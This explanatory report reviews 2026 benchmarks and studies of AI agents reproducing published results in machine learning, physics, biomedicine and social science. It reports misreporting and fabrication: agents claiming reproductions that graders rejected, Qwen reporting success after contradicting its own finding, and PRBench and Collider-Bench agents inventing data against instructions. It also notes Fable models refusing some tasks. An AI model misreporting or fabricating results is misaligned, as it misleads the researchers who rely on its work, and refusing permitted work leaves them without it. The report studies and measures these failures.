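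More generally, agents in the logs succeeded 95% of the time when they diagnosed a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 68% when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it probably doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code mainly on hard tasks. Agents in Codex CLI made direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

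Time limits complicate the comparison, because CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task and the other scaffolds allowed 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. More time therefore probably explains part of Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent, but it can't explain the low score of GPT-5.4, which had the same five hours. The version of a scaffold can also affect scores. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one, in which it ran fewer commands and wrote much less.

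### Agents can't tell when they are right

An agent that fails one task in twenty is most useful if it can identify the task it failed. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%.

The agents' confidence ratings were low, and no agent's ratings separated successes from failures better than chance. Using them to decide which reproductions to check would therefore work no better than picking at random. Confidence was lower in runs with more failed commands, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to the final outcome. Failed commands are a normal part of getting old software to work.

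### Does an agent save people time?

An agent with a high benchmark score may still be unhelpful, because correcting its mistakes can take a person longer than doing the work alone. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomized experiment on 20 papers from outside CORE-Bench. Ten were award-winning machine-learning papers, and ten were social-science papers that the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published studies, had already examined. The researchers chose one result to reproduce from each paper. They didn't require working code, and they deliberately included two papers that the institute hadn't been able to reproduce perfectly.

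Five members of the research team, all with a master's degree in data science, worked on ten papers each. Each person did five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five by hand, using web searches but no generative AI. Papers and methods were assigned at random, with at least one attempt by each method per paper. Each of the 50 sessions had a three-hour limit.

Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster than others, so the researchers estimated the effect of the agent with a regression that allows for both:

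log(duration) = baseline + paper + person + β (if working by hand)

The estimate for β was 0.7485. Since e^0.7485 is 2.11, sessions by hand lasted about 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio.

The three-hour time limit probably makes the agent's advantage look smaller than it was. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the limit without a result, and the regression treats them as if they had finished at three hours. None of the sessions with the agent reached the limit.

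The agent made people faster, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate. With the agent, 18 of 25 sessions matched the published result within the tolerance. By hand, 15 of 25 did, and five of the other ten ran out of time. Among sessions that finished, 72% matched with the agent and 75% by hand, although the unfinished ones may have involved harder papers.

The experiment mostly compared working by hand with supervising an agent, not with collaborating closely with one. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the person only started the agent and let it work. In some of the others, the person's help was valuable. One agent worked out that training all 40 models in a paper would take more than ten days and asked what to do. The person agreed to use the authors' trained models instead. Another agent ran the code on the wrong data sample until the person pointed it to the paper.

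All five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how quickly they worked. Award-winning papers may also have better code than most, and the researchers chose only results they expected to take less than 45 minutes of computing. A twofold speed-up is plausible for papers like these, but five people and 20 papers are too few to show whether it holds in other fields. The figure also doesn't account for what people learn about a paper by working through its code themselves.

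### Should a saturated benchmark be retired?

Developers often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing bugs in open-source software, to a successor, SWE-bench Pro. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recite details of some problems or their solutions from memory, a problem that repairing the tests would not have solved.

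Nadgir and colleagues call this habit "retire-and-replace" and argue that it suits developers competing for the highest accuracy better than people who want to know how well an agent does a job. Users also care about things other than accuracy, such as cost. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. Researchers who abandon a benchmark at saturation also do so just when agents are good enough to expose its faults.

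The argument for repair is strong because 31 of 45 tasks needed it. The broader argument for keeping old benchmarks is weaker, because the best evidence that agents save people time came from 20 new papers, not from CORE-Bench. Reading logs will also show when an agent looks up an answer, but may not show when a model has memorized one in training.

The main reason to want a harder test is that CORE-Bench contains only code that already runs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes this as a clear selection bias. Siegel and colleagues had defended the choice by saying they were testing agents, not papers. Salunkhe and colleagues object that such a benchmark can't show how agents perform on the many papers released without working code. When Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, he acknowledged that it also excludes code that takes longer than 45 minutes to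 run and covers only selected results from each paper.

Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. They consider saturation good news if the test is valid and the top scores reflect real mastery, but say a test needs revision or expansion if it is too small or too narrow to reveal the remaining differences between agents. CORE-Bench fits both descriptions, because agents have mastered short, well-packaged code and the benchmark has few tasks that test them on anything else.

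Some of the people who defend keeping old benchmarks also want harder tests, though not necessarily more benchmarks. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the CORE-Bench repairs, argue that developers can optimize for any task precise enough to grade automatically. They propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying closely what the agents do. This approach gives up standardized comparison, since each test may consist of a single task that nobody can repeat exactly.

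In 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on less carefully selected papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best agent reproduced 41%.

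## Can agents recover a published result from whatever its authors released?

In 2026, the agents that researchers tested usually could not recover a paper's published result from what its authors had released, but those agents were not the best available. The 41% figure comes from RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues at the University of Illinois released in September 2026. Unlike CORE-Bench, RECLAIM uses the released materials for its 100 machine-learning papers unchanged, so it can show how much an agent's success depends on what the authors released.

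The papers fall into three tiers. In the Run tier (34 papers), the authors released code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the agent may only have to load the trained model and measure its performance. In the Retrain tier (33 papers), there are no weights, so the agent has to train the model first. In the Reimplement tier (33 papers), the data is public but there is no code, so the agent has to rebuild the method from the paper.

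### One number per paper

A paper can contain hundreds of results. Before any agent starts, Salunkhe and colleagues choose one from each paper, the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the paper's central claim. They also decide in advance what counts as a match and how much computing the agent may use.

Their running example is *SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts CLIP, a model that links images with text, to new tasks using only forward passes. The method runs the model and looks at its output, but skips the backward calculation that normally shows how to adjust a model. That calculation needs a lot of memory, so without it a small device could do the tuning. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land, after tuning on 16 labelled examples of each type. The agent gets the paper, links to the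 released materials and the target number, and has to work out from the paper which settings produced that result.

If a paper gives no tolerance of its own, a result may differ from a target like this by up to 5% of the target:

|result − 79.42| ≤ 0.05 × 79.42

Any accuracy between 75.45% and 83.39% therefore counts. Of the 100 targets, 62 are single numbers like this one. In another 21, the new method has to beat a baseline by any margin, and in 14 the result has to reach a threshold.

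The 5% rule can be too generous. One paper reports that its change to a language model lowers perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. Any result from 24.47 to 27.05 is within 5% of 25.76, so even the unchanged model would pass. One agent's attempt counted as a reproduction even though the change lowered perplexity only from 25.07 to 24.93, about a seventh of the published improvement.

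The computing budget is measured in H100-hours, or hours of work on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the EuroSAT experiment needs 0.07 H100-hours, about four minutes. The agent gets 8 because each paper receives the smallest of three budgets (8, 32 or 96 H100-hours) that covers its estimate.

### A balanced sample

An AI agent read 1,000 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers and checked whether the promised code, data and weights were accessible. It fully verified 687 papers. Of these, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest had no experiments or relied on materials nobody else could get. Salunkhe and colleagues drew 200 of the usable papers, checked each by hand and kept 100. They excluded experiments that needed more than 96 H100-hours or a paid model, so the benchmark doesn't cover the most expensive research.

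Salunkhe and colleagues made the tiers equal in size because a sample in the conference's own proportions would have included only about a dozen papers without code, too few to measure success on them with any precision. Reweighting the results to match the conference raises the best agent's overall success rate from 27% to about 30%. This figure is still rough, because the selection also favoured some sizes of experiment over others.

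A new edition each year would use papers that are less likely to be in models' training data. This is already a concern with the first edition, because all four agents came out after its papers did and may have been trained on the released code. But editions may differ in difficulty, so a rise in scores from one year to the next won't by itself prove that agents have improved.

### What the agents achieved

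Four models each tried once to reproduce each paper, using the same simple scaffold. Another language model graded the attempts from logs and output files, and its grades mostly matched those of human graders. It confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts as reproductions.

| Model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
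| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

None of these models was among the strongest of 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the table doesn't show the best that agents could do that year. Each model had only one attempt per paper, so a gap as small as the one between DeepSeek and Muse Spark could be luck.

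The agents' own verdicts differed from the grader's. They claimed 128 reproductions in total. MiniMax claimed 43, but the grader judged 10 of its attempts successful, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and the grader judged 27 successful.

The models differed much more in how many papers they at least partly reproduced than in how many they fully reproduced. The grader scores each attempt from 0 to 10, where 8 or more means reproduced and 6 or 7 means partly reproduced, usually because the agent ran the right experiment but got the wrong number. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark at least partly reproduced 23 of the 33 papers, DeepSeek 22 and MiniMax 9. They fully reproduced 9, 9 and 5, respectively.

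In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, and it is hard to know how many of these near misses were the agent's fault. No person has repeated these experiments on the same machines, so the cause could be a mistake by the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper. In one case, MiniMax trained a model to solve arithmetic word problems, and the model got 39% right, while the paper reports about 46%. The paper describes a test set of 300 problems, but the file its authors released contains 200.

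### The effect of missing code and weights

Missing weights made little difference to the success rate, which was 23% with weights and 22% without across all four agents. Only DeepSeek did clearly better with weights (41% versus 27%), and with so few papers per tier, that gap could easily be chance. When weights are released, the agent doesn't have to train a model, but it may pick the wrong file. Agents measured the wrong model or dataset in 18 of 136 attempts in the Run tier and 9 of 132 in the Retrain tier.

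Missing code mattered more. Every agent had its lowest success rate in the Reimplement tier, and DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12% is too large to attribute to chance. The drop may still overstate the effect of missing code, because the tiers contain different papers. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the average experiment needs 4 H100-hours in the Run tier and 19 in the Reimplement tier, so larger experiments may explain some of the gap. Some may also come from agents having seen the released code in training.

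*From Reproduction to Replication* introduces a cleaner test, AutoExperiment, which varies the amount of code provided while keeping the paper the same. The agent receives working code with a chosen number of functions removed, and must rewrite the missing functions from the paper's description and run the experiment. This isolates the effect of missing code, but the benchmark covers only four papers and removes at most five functions.

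The evidence from human researchers is similar. Gundersen and colleagues had far more success reproducing papers that came with code, and poor documentation or missing parts rarely stopped them. Agents may benefit in the same way, since even untidy code settles many questions that a paper leaves open.

Authors now share much more than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the reproducible share of AI papers rose from 28% to 64% between 2014 and 2024. It bases this estimate on how often Gundersen and colleagues succeeded in reproducing papers with and without code. The trend is probably real, but the percentages rest on attempts to reproduce only 22 papers, and nobody tried to reproduce the papers the estimate covers.

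### Where attempts went wrong

A language model read the record of each attempt and gave it one main label. The table compares the two weaker agents, Qwen and MiniMax, with the two stronger ones, DeepSeek and Muse Spark. Each pair made 200 attempts.

| Main outcome | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 23 | 49 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 23 | 53 |
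| Wrote the method without checking it against the paper | 43 | 20 |
| Ran a different experiment | 27 | 19 |
| Ended before the experiment produced a number | 25 | 6 |
| Couldn't get the software to work | 19 | 5 |
| Measured the wrong model or dataset | 17 | 21 |
| Never started an experiment | 6 | 7 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 5 | 4 |
| No label | 12 | 16 |

The most common mistake was to write all or part of the method without comparing any results with the paper's. In one attempt, MiniMax was rebuilding a method for recognising rare kinds of image. The paper reports 61.4% accuracy for the standard method and 65.9% for the new one. MiniMax's version of the standard method reached only 54.2%, a sign that something basic was wrong, but it built the new method on top anyway and ended at 40.8%. If it had first compared its result for the standard method with the paper's,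 as in the example of the bird recordings, it would have known to look for the fault before going on.

The stronger pair made this mistake less than half as often, but the count didn't fall steadily as agents got better. MiniMax made it 27 times, Qwen 16, DeepSeek 13 and Muse Spark 7, so DeepSeek, the best agent, did only slightly better than Qwen. The stronger pair also had fewer attempts that ended before producing a number, mainly because Qwen alone accounted for 19 of the 31. Some of the software failures happened because the computers have ARM processors, which many scientific packages don't support. DeepSeek had the same problem and solved it for at least one package by building it from source.

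Agents did not become less likely to measure the wrong model or dataset. Better programming may not help much, because the released files can be misleading. For seven papers, the documentation or settings released with a model contradict the paper. To avoid the error, an agent has to routinely check that files are what their names suggest. Muse Spark made the error more often than any other agent, although it was otherwise among the most careful.

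Agents also contradicted their own earlier findings. Qwen had to test a route-planning method with one option switched off. It found that the program treated the word "False" as true, which left the option on. One step later, it wrote that the option was off, and it then reported that it had reproduced the result. Its figure of 2.86% matched the paper's result with the option on, but the target, with the option off, was 3.25%.

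At least one recorded failure is debatable. DeepSeek evaluated a released object-detection model and got 46.3%, exactly the published figure. The grader counted this as the wrong experiment because the target described training the model as well as evaluating it. But the benchmark estimates that the task takes 0.64 H100-hours, which seems to be enough only for evaluation.

Agents ran the authors' own program in 58 of the 73 successful reproductions, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Part of that difference arises because papers without code have no such program to run. The best attempts also checked what the program was doing. On a paper about predicting links in networks, Muse Spark found that the training script accepted a setting of 0.9 but never passed it to the model, which used 0.5 instead. After it fixed this, five training runs averaged 98.90%, compared with 98.89% in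 the paper.

### Was computing power the limit?

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing power did not limit the agents. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget, and all attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. Similarly, 97.4% of attempts at MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing what it does, used less than half of the tokens allowed.

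Unspent budget is weaker evidence than it looks, because the budgets were much larger than the experiments. Adding up the estimates for all 100 papers shows that an agent that ran every experiment exactly once would have used only 45% of its hours. The instructions also told agents not to add extra runs just to use up the budget. It is more informative to compare what agents spent with what the experiments needed:

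| Budget per paper | Papers | Estimated need, share of budget | Spent, share of budget | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100-hours | 59 | 17% | 35% | 4.80 |
| 32 H100-hours | 29 | 46% | 26% | 3.55 |
| 96 H100-hours | 12 | 56% | 6% | 2.54 |

On the small experiments, agents used about twice the estimated requirement, so they had room to make mistakes and try again. On the largest, they used about a ninth of it, and only one of 48 attempts succeeded. Most of those attempts can't have run the full experiment even once. The estimates are uncertain, since only 20 of the 100 came directly from the papers, but they would have to be very wrong to change this conclusion.

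The agents had far more GPU time for the large experiments than they used, and their own planning often held them back. DeepSeek used 37 of its 96 hours on a language-model experiment, but a time limit it had set itself stopped the baseline run after 205 training steps. This left it without a fair comparison, and 59 hours went unused.

Time limits may have mattered more than the GPU budget. The average experiment in the largest group needs about 54 H100-hours, or more than two days on a single GPU. Each GPU session had a time limit, and the job that kept the model running could have one too. An agent could finish sooner by using several GPUs at once, but only if it planned for that and the experiment could be split up. Salunkhe and colleagues note that in NatureBench, where every task has a four-hour limit, 24.4% of failed attempts ran short of time or budget.

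## How do agents fare in physics, biomedicine and the social sciences?

In 2026, agents reproduced most of the target results in a set of psychology papers when they had the authors' code, about 60% of the papers in a biomedical test, and few or none of the physics papers. The tests used different tasks and standards of success, so these figures don't rank the fields by difficulty. An agent reproducing a machine-learning paper mostly writes Python and trains models. In other fields, it may have to build an antenna in a commercial simulator, obtain patient data that only approved researchers can download, or work out which survey respondents the authors left out.

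### Rebuilding physics papers

PRBench, which Qiu and colleagues released in March 2026, has 30 tasks from more than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics. The groups picked papers that describe their method in enough detail to follow and whose main results come from numerical calculations that take at most a few hours. The agent gets the paper and a list of required outputs, and hands in code, a written analysis and data files. It works in an isolated environment with 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 13 minutes to six hours.

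A second agent grades the work against the experts' own reproduction. Agreement with the experts' data makes up 60% of the score, correct code 30%, and completeness and understanding of the method 5% each. A run counts as a full success only if it scores above 90% on all four. Each agent tried every task three times.

| Agent | Understanding | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
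| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 62% | 22% | 11% | 81% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63% | 19% | 9% | 84% | 19% |
| MiniMax 2.7 in OpenCode | 56% | 16% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 51% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 18% |

No agent fully succeeded at any task. The best one usually identified the right method and delivered nearly all the files, but the numbers in them were mostly wrong. The overall score depends heavily on how the four parts are weighted. With equal weights, the same work would have earned 58.5% instead of 34%.

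Many of the mistakes were tiny. In one task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) turned a whole array of results into invalid values. In another, the agent did not reorder the frequencies before a Fourier transform when reconstructing a laser pulse. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the required time window, so the output was practically zero everywhere. In a task on the theory of quarks, the agent misread k, the older paper's symbol for the tension of the "string" between quarks, as κ, a different quantity in modern software.

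Such mistakes often cause no error message. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause, for example by testing part of the program on a case with a known answer. In several tasks, the agent made up data instead. One agent couldn't get an essential stage of the method to work when simulating a chain of interacting quantum particles. It wrote plotting scripts that drew decay curves from constants it had typed in, not from the simulation, although the instructions forbade this.

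### The right number from the wrong physics

An agent may match a number in a paper without reproducing the physics. One PRBench task concerns the structure of atomic nuclei. In the paper's method, every proton and neutron moves in a field that all the others produce, so the program has to recalculate the field and the motion in turn until they agree. The agent used a much simpler fixed field. It still got reasonable values for the binding energy and radius of the nuclei, so a grader who checked only those would have accepted the wrong model. But the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the task allowed an error of only 0.5 million.

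A match can also come from a simulation that hasn't converged. To simulate radio waves around an antenna, a program divides space into small cells and calculates the field in each one. The answer depends on cell size until the cells are small enough, so engineers repeat the calculation with smaller cells and trust the answer once it stops changing.

Suppose a published antenna works best at 3.45 GHz. An agent makes its model of the antenna slightly too long, which lowers the true value for that model to 3.40 GHz. It also simulates the model with cells that are too large, which happens to raise the result by 0.05 GHz. The agent reports 3.45 GHz, which matches the paper only because the two errors cancel. Smaller cells would give 3.40 GHz, which is more accurate for the antenna the agent modeled but would look like a worse reproduction.

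Convergence isn't enough either, because a calculation can converge even when it models the wrong problem. In one task from *PaperBenchX*, agents had to simulate a smartphone with eight antennas. Claude Opus 5 refined its models until the results barely changed, using more than half a million cells for each version of the phone. It still missed the paper's central result, about how well the antennas accept power at their working frequency, and scored 41.3%.

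### Specialist simulators

*PaperBenchX*, which the company UniPat AI released in October 2026, is designed to separate these cases. Each task focuses on one claim from a paper and comes with the simulation software for that field. The hidden rubric has separate requirements for modelling (whether the agent set up the right system), execution (whether the simulation ran and, where necessary, converged) and validation (whether the evidence supports the paper's claim). A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

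UniPat AI tested ten models once on each of 93 tasks, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. The two OpenAI models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The table shows the five best models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Tasks fully reproduced | Mean score | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 (14.0%) | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
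| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 (12.9%) | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 (11.8%) | 58.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 (9.7%) | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 (7.5%) | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Average of all ten | 8 (8.6%) | 49.3% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

The differences between the top scores are too small to rank the models. The Fable scores also include work by Opus 5, which UniPat AI used for the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused and the 13 that Fable 5 refused.

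On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten models achieved a full reproduction. Experts had solved every task within the same limits, so most of these failures can't be due to the papers themselves. Agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts passed the 90% threshold.

In one example, the agent had to run 39 versions of a simulation of a device that guides light from an optical fibre into a chip. GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation, because in one version hardly any light of one polarization reached the chip. Kimi K3 had the best model of the device, but its simulation of light travelling through the device produced invalid values. UniPat AI recommends checking one case at each stage before starting the full set.

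Working longer didn't reliably help. An agent that has set up the wrong system can spend hours refining it. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, but their scores were nearly the same. On the smartphone task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%.

Of the benchmark's 93 tasks, 70 concern radio waves or light, although UniPat AI describes it as a test across scientific disciplines. The average score was 34% for radio filters and related surfaces and 84% for computational materials science, which has only four tasks. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well agents handle electromagnetic simulation and gives little information about how they perform in chemistry or biology.

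### Particle physics without the original software

The teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) don't release all the software they use to analyse collisions, so outsiders have to approximate it with public tools. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using ten tasks from four LHC searches for hypothetical particles. The agent gets the paper, public simulation tools, 128 processor cores and 2.5 hours. It has to predict how many collisions of a certain kind the detector would have recorded if the particles existed, sorted into bins by a quantity such as missing momentum.

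In simplified form, the prediction for bin k is

yₖ = L × σ × β × Nₖ / N

where L is the size of the dataset, σ measures how often collisions produce the particles, and β is the share that decay in the relevant way. The agent simulates N collisions, of which Nₖ pass the paper's selection rules and land in bin k. Faroughy and colleagues compare the predictions yₖ with the reference values yₖ* through a relative error:

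d = √( Σ(yₖ − yₖ*)² / Σ(yₖ*)² )

An attempt passes if d is below 0.33, the largest error in a set of runs in which a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7. The supervised runs therefore meet the standard more or less by definition.

Even the strongest of the six agents passed only some of the tasks. The agents predicted the shape of the distribution better than the total number of collisions. If an agent applies every selection rule correctly but uses twice the correct σ, every prediction doubles and d is 1, three times the limit. In several runs, agents looked up σ for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass, or calculated it correctly but didn't use it.

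The supervised runs suggest that judgement was a bigger obstacle than programming. The model wrote most of the code in those runs too, while the physicist checked whether results were plausible and made decisions such as which σ to use. Time also limited the agents working alone. In one run, Opus 4.7 corrected its simulation, which had treated an invisible particle as visible, but the corrected version didn't finish in time, so the agent's final numbers came from the faulty one.

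Faroughy and colleagues also had a language model inspect 364 runs for invented results. It flagged about 6% of them, mostly runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 submitted usable results in every inspected run, so stronger models may invent fewer results. Qiu and colleagues' examples show that the problem also occurred outside particle physics.

### Biomedicine and the data nobody can download

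In biomedicine, even a capable agent may fail before it writes any code because it can't get the data it needs through a web browser. Hospital records and people's genetic data are often available only to researchers who apply for access and agree to conditions on their use.

O'Connell, in *ClaroAI-Bench*, measures this directly. The benchmark uses 35 papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with subjects ranging from genomics and medical imaging to epidemiology. The agent has to locate the data and code, set up the software, run the analysis and compare the results with the paper's. Five separate scores cover whether

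- the data can be found,
- the data can be accessed,
- the code is available,
- the software environment can be rebuilt, and
- the results can be reproduced.

Claude Code with all its tools reproduced 20 of the 33 papers that involve computation, or 60.6% (95% confidence interval 42% to 76%). A simpler agent with only a command line reproduced none. A command line is in principle enough to download data and run programs, so the difference probably comes more from how well the scaffold keeps a long job going than from any single tool.

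The first four scores mostly describe the paper, and they predicted the fifth fairly well (rank correlation 0.68). Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high for reproduced results as restricted papers. Some of that gap may exist because authors who share their materials also document them better or run simpler analyses. But part of it is unavoidable, since nobody can rerun an analysis without its data. A low score on restricted papers is useful information about biomedical research, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the agent is bad at biology.

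The papers' scores are also partly subjective. Three language models agreed closely about whether code was available (correlations of 0.85 to 0.97) but less closely about whether the software environment could be rebuilt (0.51 to 0.81), which *ClaroAI-Bench* found was the dimension they disagreed on most. It is hard to tell from a list of libraries whether they will still install.

### What happens when biologists supply the data

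*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) removes the problem of access by giving agents the raw data, an average of 67 gigabytes per task. Its 20 tasks come from published studies in computational biology. The agent also gets a research objective and a general analysis plan, and has to produce between 4 and 14 outputs, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of cells than in another. A program compares each output with the published version, and the score is the share that match closely enough.

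GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models in August 2026, with 48%. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard for the test, Gemini 4 Argon led in October with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with only 20 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 47.0% at about a quarter of Gemini's cost.

So agents often fail even when they have the data and someone else has chosen the methods. Longer chains of analysis lowered the pass rate only modestly. Averaged over the 13 models, outputs that come straight from the raw data passed 30% of the time, and those that need at least three stages passed 24%. If each stage had independently succeeded 30% of the time, fewer than 3% of three-stage chains would have worked. Failures therefore seem to cluster in certain runs and tasks. Some later results may also survive small errors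 in earlier ones, since a slightly different count of gene activity can still point to the same biological process.

The logs fit this explanation. Stopping too early and repeating the same failed step were both at least twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as across all runs. In the best quarter, only one run stopped early and none got stuck in a loop.

Koch points out that the strict comparison may penalize a valid analysis that differs from the published one, which is why the tasks specify the methods. Errors in the original papers also end up in the answer key. Edison Scientific has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds research agents, but it didn't enter one of its own products on the leaderboard.

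### Social science with and without the authors' code

Agents have done better in the social sciences, where datasets are often smaller and programs shorter. Alizadeh et al. built SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark used in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, with 221 tasks from four disciplines. They included only studies whose results either could be fully reproduced from the available materials or clearly couldn't be, because data were missing. This makes it easier to distinguish an agent's errors from problems with the original study. Both agents tested, Claude Code and Codex, reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did significantly better.

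A smaller study gives a better idea of how much of this success depends on the authors' code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) uses 16 papers that *Psychological Science* published in 2025, after people working on the journal's own check had confirmed that the results could be reproduced. The researchers divided the papers into 35 tasks. Two agents each attempted every task twice, once with the authors' code and once with only the manuscript, its supplement and the data, for a total of 140 runs.

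A target in this study is a group of numbers that the paper reports together, and it counts as reproduced only if every number matches.

| Model | Targets reproduced with the code | Targets reproduced without the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 41.3% |

Agents scored about 30 percentage points lower without the code. This is better evidence of the code's effect than RECLAIM's comparison of machine-learning papers with and without code, because here the agents worked on the same papers both times. The effect was much larger than the difference between the two models.

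Which model did better depends on how the scoring treats rounding. In the table, a number is correct if it rounds to the published one. Under a fixed tolerance, which was often narrower than the paper's own rounding, GPT-5.5's result with the code falls to 57.4%, while Claude's hardly changes. Across both agents and both conditions, the success rate also ranged from 30% for one paper to 87% for another, so a different choice of 16 papers could easily have changed the overall figures.

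Agents with the code still missed more than a quarter of the targets, which is surprising because people had already reproduced these papers. One cause was software the agents couldn't run. In some cases, they replaced the original program with their own version of the same statistical method, which gave slightly different numbers. The researchers are still having people classify the other errors.

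### Where the missing steps go

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) focused on rebuilding, and traced failures both to the agents' mistakes and to papers that left out necessary details.

The second cause is easy to underestimate in social science because the statistics can look simple. Suppose a paper reports that people who read an article trusted the government more, "controlling for demographics" and "excluding inattentive participants". An agent given the survey responses still has to decide which questions count as demographics, whether to treat age as a number or a set of groups, and how many attention checks a participant could fail before being excluded. Each choice changes the result a little. The authors' code records these decisions, which probably explains much of the 30-point gap in the psychology study.

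An agent that can see the published results could try different choices until its numbers agree with them, and a match would then be weak evidence that it had understood the analysis. In the psychology study, agents weren't allowed to change their exclusions or statistical model to get closer to the paper once they had produced a complete set of results, and the researchers searched the logs for violations. They accept that this can't completely rule out copying. The rule also makes the test harder than ordinary reproduction work, in which a person who gets the wrong number of participants would reread the exclusion rules and try again.

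### Testing a claim on new data

ReplicatorBench also requires the agent to find new data. The Center for Open Science (2026), a US organization that promotes open research, presents it as the first result of a wider effort to test how well agents can carry out the research process.

An agent looking for data has to judge whether what it finds is suitable, because even a flawless analysis of the wrong data will answer the wrong question. For the claim about trust in government, the agent might find a survey from another country with a similar question. It would have to decide whether "confidence in parliament" measures the same thing, and whether the sample is large enough to detect the effect.

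The agent's final verdict alone is weak evidence about this. The human teams found support for 20 of the 39 claims, so an agent that declared every claim confirmed would agree with them 51% of the time. An agent would need to agree with them on about 26 claims before luck became an unlikely explanation. It could also use an unsuitable dataset and still happen to reach the human team's verdict, like the nuclear model that gave the right radius. A grader therefore has to look at the choice of data and the design of the analysis as well as the verdict.

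### What would help in each field

In most of these tests, agents were better at writing a plausible analysis than at getting the right numbers from it. The remedy that would help most depends on the field.

In physics, better agents could close most of the gap, since experts have already reproduced the tasks. Physicists can also catch errors without knowing the answer, by checking that energy is conserved, shrinking the cells of a simulation, or trying a special case with an exact solution. Agents could run these checks themselves but rarely did.

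Social scientists have fewer such checks. A regression that includes the wrong participants still runs and violates no physical law, so often the only sign of the error is that the result differs from the published one. With new data, even that sign is missing. More computing power would probably not help much, because a typical run in the psychology study took 7 to 18 minutes. The easiest improvement would be for authors to publish their code. In biomedicine, many failures will remain until someone with permission to use the data runs the analysis or lets the agent run it in a secure system.

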